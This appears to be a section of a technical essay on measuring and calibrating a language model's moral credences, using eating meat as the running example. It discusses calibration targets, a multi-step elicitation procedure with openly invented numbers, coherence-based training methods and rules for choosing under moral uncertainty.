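This comes closest to a direct martingale test on moral questions, although some opinions on r/ChangeMyView aren't moral ones. It tests a model's reasoning about a claim rather than its predictions of what people will say. No published study seems to have tested those predictions by giving a model some people's answers to a moral question, having it simulate more, and checking whether the share of "yes" drifts. The World Values Survey would provide suitable data, since many people answer the same questions. A base or Spectrum-tuned model would be the best choice, because an ordinary instruction-tuned model might just repeat the same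 answer.

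## Eliciting moral uncertainty and checking its calibration

People ask chatbots whether eating meat is wrong, so developers have to decide how much doubt a model should express. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge well when they have no specific instruction. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty in the new version includes being truthful about uncertainty, and supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves.

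Both aims apply to the question about meat. An assistant misleads the user if it replies with a flat "no" when its probabilities are close to even. But "60%" may be no more truthful if a different wording would have produced 45%, and a bare number does little to help the user think. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which gives little guidance on difficult cases. A contested moral question is a difficult case, and before a model can be truthful about its uncertainty, we need a way to tell whether the number it gives is good.

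### Possible targets for calibration

To check whether a model's 60% is calibrated, we need many claims to which the model gives about 60% probability, and a standard for deciding which of them are true. For moral questions, there are four candidate standards, if we count the model's own answers.

| Compare the model's probabilities with | What this measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of many people's answers | Knowledge of public opinion | Whether the majority is right |
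| One person's held-out answers | Knowledge of that person's values | Whether that person is right |
| People's judgments after deliberation | Skill at forecasting where discussion leads | Whether discussion leads to the truth |
| The model's own other answers | Coherence | Everything outside the model |

The spread of human answers is the easiest to obtain. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian et al., 2024) used a collection of 10,000 pairs of actions for which crowd workers had chosen the less ethical action. It compared the workers' votes with the token probabilities of GPT-4o and three small open models. In one pair, the actions were posting amateur work on a piano forum and being angry with a boyfriend for his lack of trust. 80% of people chose the second action as less ethical, and GPT-4o gave that choice a probability of 99.8%.

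Senthilkumar and colleagues count this as a success, since the small models favoured the other action. But it is a poor forecast of the votes, with a log loss of about 1.25. A forecast of 80% would score 0.50, and a forecast of 50% would score 0.69. Across all the pairs, the small models' average loss was between 0.71 and 0.74, and further training on human judgments only reduced it to between 0.68 and 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as seems likely, the models had learned almost nothing about how opinion divides. These are old models, but it is still easy to make the mistake of rewarding a confident answer on the majority's side.

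Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used far more data, over 250,000 annotations of tweets, Reddit comments and news passages. Human annotators and models identified which of five moral concerns, such as care, fairness or loyalty, each text expressed. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19% of the concerns present, compared with 53% for the human annotators, but they raised false alarms more often (16% of the time, compared with 10%). This is good evidence that models can recognise moral language, but it isn't evidence about their moral verdicts. The models also answered only "true" or "false", so the study doesn't test the calibration of any stated probability.

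Skorski and Landowska assume that each text has a true label and that each annotator makes errors at a personal rate. Suppose three annotators have the average human error rates, and a text is initially as likely to express care as not. One "yes" multiplies the odds that it does by about 4.7, and each "no" multiplies them by about 0.59. After one "yes" and two "no" answers, the probability that the text expresses care is 62%, because people miss care that is present more often than they report care that is absent.

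That is sensible for tweets, because an expert can reread them. Skorski and Landowska had an expert check posts where the models found much more moral content than the annotators did, and the expert usually sided with the models. Applied to answers about meat, the same method would treat one side of the disagreement as mistaken. The choice of side would depend on the method's starting assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong, and the earlier proof showed that the answers alone can't confirm this assumption.

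We can test calibration without a true label by predicting a person's held-out answers. We show a model some of the person's answers, ask it to predict the rest, and repeat this for many people. Spectrum Tuning already gives well-calibrated predictions on such data. However, a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between people. If 60 of 100 people object to eating meat, a model that predicts 60% for everyone is perfectly calibrated. A model that predicts 90% for 60 of these people and 15% for the other 40 is also calibrated if both figures match the observed frequencies, but its average log loss is 0.36 instead of 0.67. We should therefore report the log loss as well as the calibration gap.

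We could also score the forecasts suggested earlier, of what people will think after a month of study and discussion. With a hundred moral questions, we could check whether groups ended with a "yes" majority in about 60% of the cases where the model gave that outcome a 60% chance. Most majorities probably wouldn't change during the month, so the model should have to beat a forecaster who assumes that none will. Good results would be evidence only about questions like the ones tested. Running the groups is expensive, but their conclusions are the best available target for anyone who wants to measure more than current opinion.

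Without any of these outcomes, we can only check whether the model's answers are coherent. This check can't distinguish a carefully considered 60% from an arbitrary one if both fit the model's other answers.

### An elicitation procedure

Since no single prompt gives a number we can trust, a reasonable procedure has several steps:

1. Name the quantity, and choose a suitable kind of model.
2. Ask in several wordings, with the options in different orders.
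3. Ask about related claims, both in one conversation and in separate ones.
4. If the quantity concerns people's answers, have the model simulate more of them.
5. Compare the model's probability before it reads some evidence with the average of its probabilities afterwards.
6. Report the spread of the results, along with any assumption that connects people's answers to moral truth.

The numbers in the following example are invented. We want to know what share of a country's adults would say that eating meat is wrong, and what credence an assistant gives to the claim that it is wrong. We use a base or Spectrum-tuned model for the share and an instruction-tuned model for the credence. We define "eating meat" as buying factory-farmed meat when other food is easily available. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, since a farmer and a campaigner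 need not agree.

We then ask for the assistant's credence in eight ways:

| Wording | "Wrong" option first | "Wrong" option second |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | 64% | 58% |
| Is eating meat immoral? | 62% | 56% |
| Do people who eat meat act wrongly? | 60% | 54% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? (100% minus the answer) | 50% | 44% |

The probability of "wrong" averages 56% across the wordings. Changing the order moves it by 6 percentage points, and asking about permissibility lowers it by 12. The first three wordings give "wrong" an average of 59%, while the last gives "permissible" 53%, so the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 112%. The nearest coherent pair is 53% for "wrong" and 47% for "permissible".

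Comparing formats also helps catch mistakes in reading the model's answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes three such mistakes in tests on small models. In one, a letter used as an answer option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results. A filter that checked whether the model had put enough probability on valid answers missed all three mistakes, but each produced a large disagreement between formats.

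For the related claims, we ask in separate conversations how likely it is that farm animals suffer badly, and how likely it is that eating meat is wrong if they do and if they don't. The assistant gives 80%, 75% and 25%. These imply a credence of

0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

which is higher than anything in the table. When we ask all the questions in one conversation, the assistant gives 60% for "wrong", 40% for "permissible", and parts that fit. It can evidently do the arithmetic, but that doesn't make 60% its settled view.

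We measure the model's uncertainty about the share of people who would say "yes" differently, by simulating more answers. We give the base model 40 real survey answers, of which 24 are "yes", and say in the prompt that they are a random sample in shuffled order. We run 20 simulations from each of ten orders to separate the effect of order from the model's uncertainty about the share. Each simulation adds 960 answers. The model gives the next person a 61% chance of saying "yes", but the simulated populations average 57% "yes", with 90% of them between 46% and 68%. Chance would usually move that average by only about 1 point, so the 4-point gap is probably real drift. The width of the range is plausible, since the +1/+2 rule would give about 47% to 72%.

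Next we tell the assistant that it will read a review of research on pain in farm animals. It assigns a 70% probability to the review finding strong evidence of suffering. Its credence that eating meat is wrong becomes 70% if the evidence is strong and 40% if it is weak, so its probability-weighted average credence afterwards is 61%, 5 points above where it started. As a control, we replace the review with an irrelevant remark. If that also changes the credence, we can't attribute the whole change to the evidence.

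The report would then give an estimated share of 57%, with a range of 46% to 68% and some downward drift. The assistant's credence is about 56%, but it varies from 44% to 65% depending on how the question is asked. A truthful reply to a user would give that range and the main reasons on each side, because the answers vary too much to justify a figure as precise as 56%.

We might also want to infer a moral credence from the simulated populations, 85% of which have a "yes" majority. Let m be the probability that a majority is right on a question like this, whichever side it takes. The credence that eating meat is wrong is then

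0.85m + 0.15(1 − m)

This is 71% if m is 0.8, 50% if m is 0.5, and 40% if m is 0.35. The simulations are the same in all three cases, so anyone who reports one of these figures should report m beside it.

### Coherence as a training target

Several of these checks produce a number that training could reduce, much as the self-consistency loss reduces drift. *Revealed Rationality* proposes a training penalty equal to the sure profit per unit staked, the measure of incoherence described earlier. A program generates events with known logical links, so nobody has to label the right answers. It also describes each problem in several ways, and an answer that changes between paraphrases counts as a violation. The paper contains no training experiments, and it warns that coherent beliefs can still be terrible.

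Coherence does bring a small guaranteed benefit. Dragonevskiy extends an earlier proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers their squared error whatever the truth turns out to be. Suppose a model gives 60% to "eating meat is wrong" and 50% to "eating meat is not wrong". Its total squared error is 0.41 if eating meat is wrong and 0.61 if it isn't. Moving the probabilities to 55% and 45%, the nearest coherent pair, lowers these errors to 0.405 and 0.605.

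However, 95% and 5% are coherent too. That pair has an error of 0.005 if eating meat is wrong and 1.805 if it isn't, so moving to it is a gamble. A coherence penalty is zero for both pairs, so it doesn't steer training toward the modest one.

Ordinary pretraining won't necessarily remove the incoherence either. Dragonevskiy imagines a body of text by two authors who contradict each other and tend to write in different styles. Suppose half of all writers think eating meat is wrong, and 80% of them write formally, while 80% of the others write informally. A perfect predictor gives "wrong" a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after an informal one. Both predictions are correct because style is evidence about the author, but a user's style is not evidence about whether eating meat is wrong. More data won't remove this difference, since log loss scores each answer separately.

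Dragonevskiy also found instability between formats in instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but its median sure loss was 0.43 on the heights of mountains and 0.48 on the lengths of rivers, where 0.5 is the maximum. Dragonevskiy attributes this to facts the model is unsure of. If so, its answers to contested moral questions could be incoherent in the same way, though nobody has tested this.

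The training experiments used the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first experiment, the model was trained to answer factual questions and penalized for any sure profit an opponent could make by betting against its probabilities. The median sure loss on claims and their negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for a version trained on the questions alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. Dragonevskiy found that some collapsed models gave everything 50%, while others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but no longer tracked the truth.

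A second experiment added an *anchor*, a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. This time eight of ten runs met the stability standard, factual accuracy was about the same as without the coherence penalty, and the sure loss between formats was about a third as large. The anchor alone did not reduce this loss, so the coherence penalty contributed to the reduction. But we have no known answer to the question about meat to use as an anchor. We could anchor the model on facts and hope that the improvement carries over to moral claims, or anchor it on public opinion, which would make its moral credence a forecast of poll results.

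Another approach changes the answers instead of the penalty. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model. This differs from de Finetti's coherence because it scores definite answers rather than probabilities. The algorithm repeatedly picks a question at random and draws a new answer given the current answers to the other questions. A setting, β, controls how strongly it favours probable combinations of answers.

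Here is an invented example with two questions:

| | Eating meat is wrong | Eating meat is not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fur farming is wrong | 35% | 30% |
| Fur farming is not wrong | 5% | 30% |

The model's probability that eating meat is wrong is 40%, so "not wrong" is the more probable answer to that question alone. But the most probable combination of answers is that both practices are wrong. At β = 1 the algorithm preserves the 40%. At β = 20 it outputs that eating meat is wrong 92% of the time, and this approaches 100% as β grows further. The model has received no new evidence or argument about animals, and the figure rises only because the opposing 60% was split between two combinations.

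So coherence training can make a moral view firmer without making it better founded. Qiu and colleagues argue that it usually helps. They prove that favouring coherent answers improves a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and that the bound is best when the model's initial probabilities closely approximate the process that generates the right answers. A pretrained model's probabilities plausibly do this for arithmetic or geography. For morality, they approximate what people write, and we would need a further argument that what people write approximates what is right. Qiu and colleagues also caution that a better lower bound doesn't show that their method beats the alternatives.

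In Qiu and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics problems, a model with one billion weights improved from 25% to 36% correct over 40 rounds. The average run peaked at 46% around round 20, though picking each run's best round exaggerates the peak somewhat. On questions that were not part of the process, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%. These gains required no new labels. But Qiu and colleagues recommend stopping early if accuracy starts to fall, and on a moral question we couldn't tell whether it was falling.

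They also consider the objection that the method might settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. They reply that most such systems are improbable given what a pretrained model has already learned. Their moral example is slavery, whose defence proved inconsistent with the idea of universal human rights. This fairly describes how some moral arguments work, and it resembles the search for what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, the state reached by revising principles and particular judgments until they agree.

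But we can't tell from incoherence alone which belief to give up. A defender of slavery could restore coherence by denying that rights are universal. Someone who thinks that needless suffering is wrong, that meat causes needless suffering, and that eating meat is fine could drop any one of the three. A language model would tend to drop whichever belief is least probable given the others, which depends partly on how often people write it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether a model's existing knowledge is enough to single out one best equilibrium.

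Developers who use such training should therefore track confidence as well as coherence. Dragonevskiy measures it with

1 − H(p) / H(0.5)

where H is entropy. The result is 0 for a probability of 50% and 1 for complete certainty. On this scale the 7-billion-weight Qwen model was close to 1 almost everywhere, so much of its apparent coherence was probably just confidence. A moral credence that went from 60% to 95% during training would rise from 0.03 to 0.71. If nothing in the training bore on the moral question, we should distrust the increase. It would also be worth checking that the trained model still changes its credence when it reads a good argument.

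### From credences to choices

How accurate a moral credence needs to be depends on how we use it. Suppose a canteen must serve everyone the same dish, either beef, cheese pasta or lentils. An assistant divides its credence between three moral views. Under each view, every dish has a score for how strong the reasons are for choosing it, which philosophers call its *choiceworthiness*. The numbers are again invented.

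| View | Credence | Beef | Cheese pasta | Lentils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using animals for food is fine | 45% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Meat is wrong, but dairy is fine | 30% | −20 | 2 | 0 |
| Meat and dairy are both wrong | 25% | −20 | −8 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −9.65 | −0.5 | 0 |

*Expected choiceworthiness* is the average score, weighted by credence:

EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a)

Here c(t) is the credence in view t, and t(a) is the score of option a under t. The rule favours lentils. A simpler rule is to follow the most probable view, which selects beef, even though the assistant thinks it 55% likely that eating meat is wrong. A third rule, the Borda count, uses only rankings. Under each view, a dish gets one point for every dish it outranks, and we weight the points by the credence in that view. Cheese pasta wins with 1.3 points, ahead of beef with 0.9 and lentils with 0.8.

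The same credences lead to a different dish under each of the three rules. Expected choiceworthiness accounts for how much is at stake, but it requires scores that are comparable across moral views, and eliciting credences doesn't supply them. If cheese pasta scored −5 instead of −8 on the strictest view, it would beat lentils. The Borda count avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the differences between scores, so it treats a grave wrong and a slight preference alike.

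Beef, by contrast, stays far behind under expected choiceworthiness. It would still score below lentils if we cut the combined credence in the two views that condemn meat to 15%. The difference between 44% and 65% in the elicitation example therefore wouldn't put beef ahead, because precise credences matter only when the options' scores are close.

Very small credences cause more trouble because they can produce outcomes that Szabo and Modgil call fanatical, in which a theory with little support has an outsized effect. If one percentage point moves from the first view to a new one that gives lentils a score of −1,000 and the other dishes zero, the expected score of lentils falls from 0 to −10, and cheese pasta has the highest expected score. A language model's token probabilities are never exactly zero, and a stated 1% could easily be an artefact of wording. Expected choiceworthiness can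 therefore be most sensitive to the credences we can measure least well.

Szabo and Modgil's proposal adjusts the credences separately for each action, depending on context. In their example, a firefighting robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a duty-based theory. The robot can't reliably predict the consequences of saving the insulin in the left room, so for that action utilitarianism gets a reliability of 0.1 and the duty-based theory gets 1. Multiplying each credence by its reliability gives 0.06 and 0.40, which become 13% and 87% after rescaling. Both theories are reliable for saving the patient in the right room, so the credences stay at 60% and 40%.

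This can produce a surprising result. In another version, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, while a second theory scores them 4 and 3. Both theories prefer the left room. With credences of 60% and 40% for the left room, and 13% and 87% for the right, the expected scores are

left: 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total, and they argue that it needn't be a flaw.

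They may be correct for weights that combine a society's opinions, but the result is hard to accept for credences in the truth of a theory. Whether a theory is true doesn't depend on which room the robot is considering, and with any single set of credences the left room would win by exactly 1 point. If the robot can't predict how much good the insulin will do, its estimate of the consequences should reflect that doubt. Similarly, an assistant that distrusts its information about farm animals should adjust its probability that they suffer badly and leave its credence in each moral theory unchanged.
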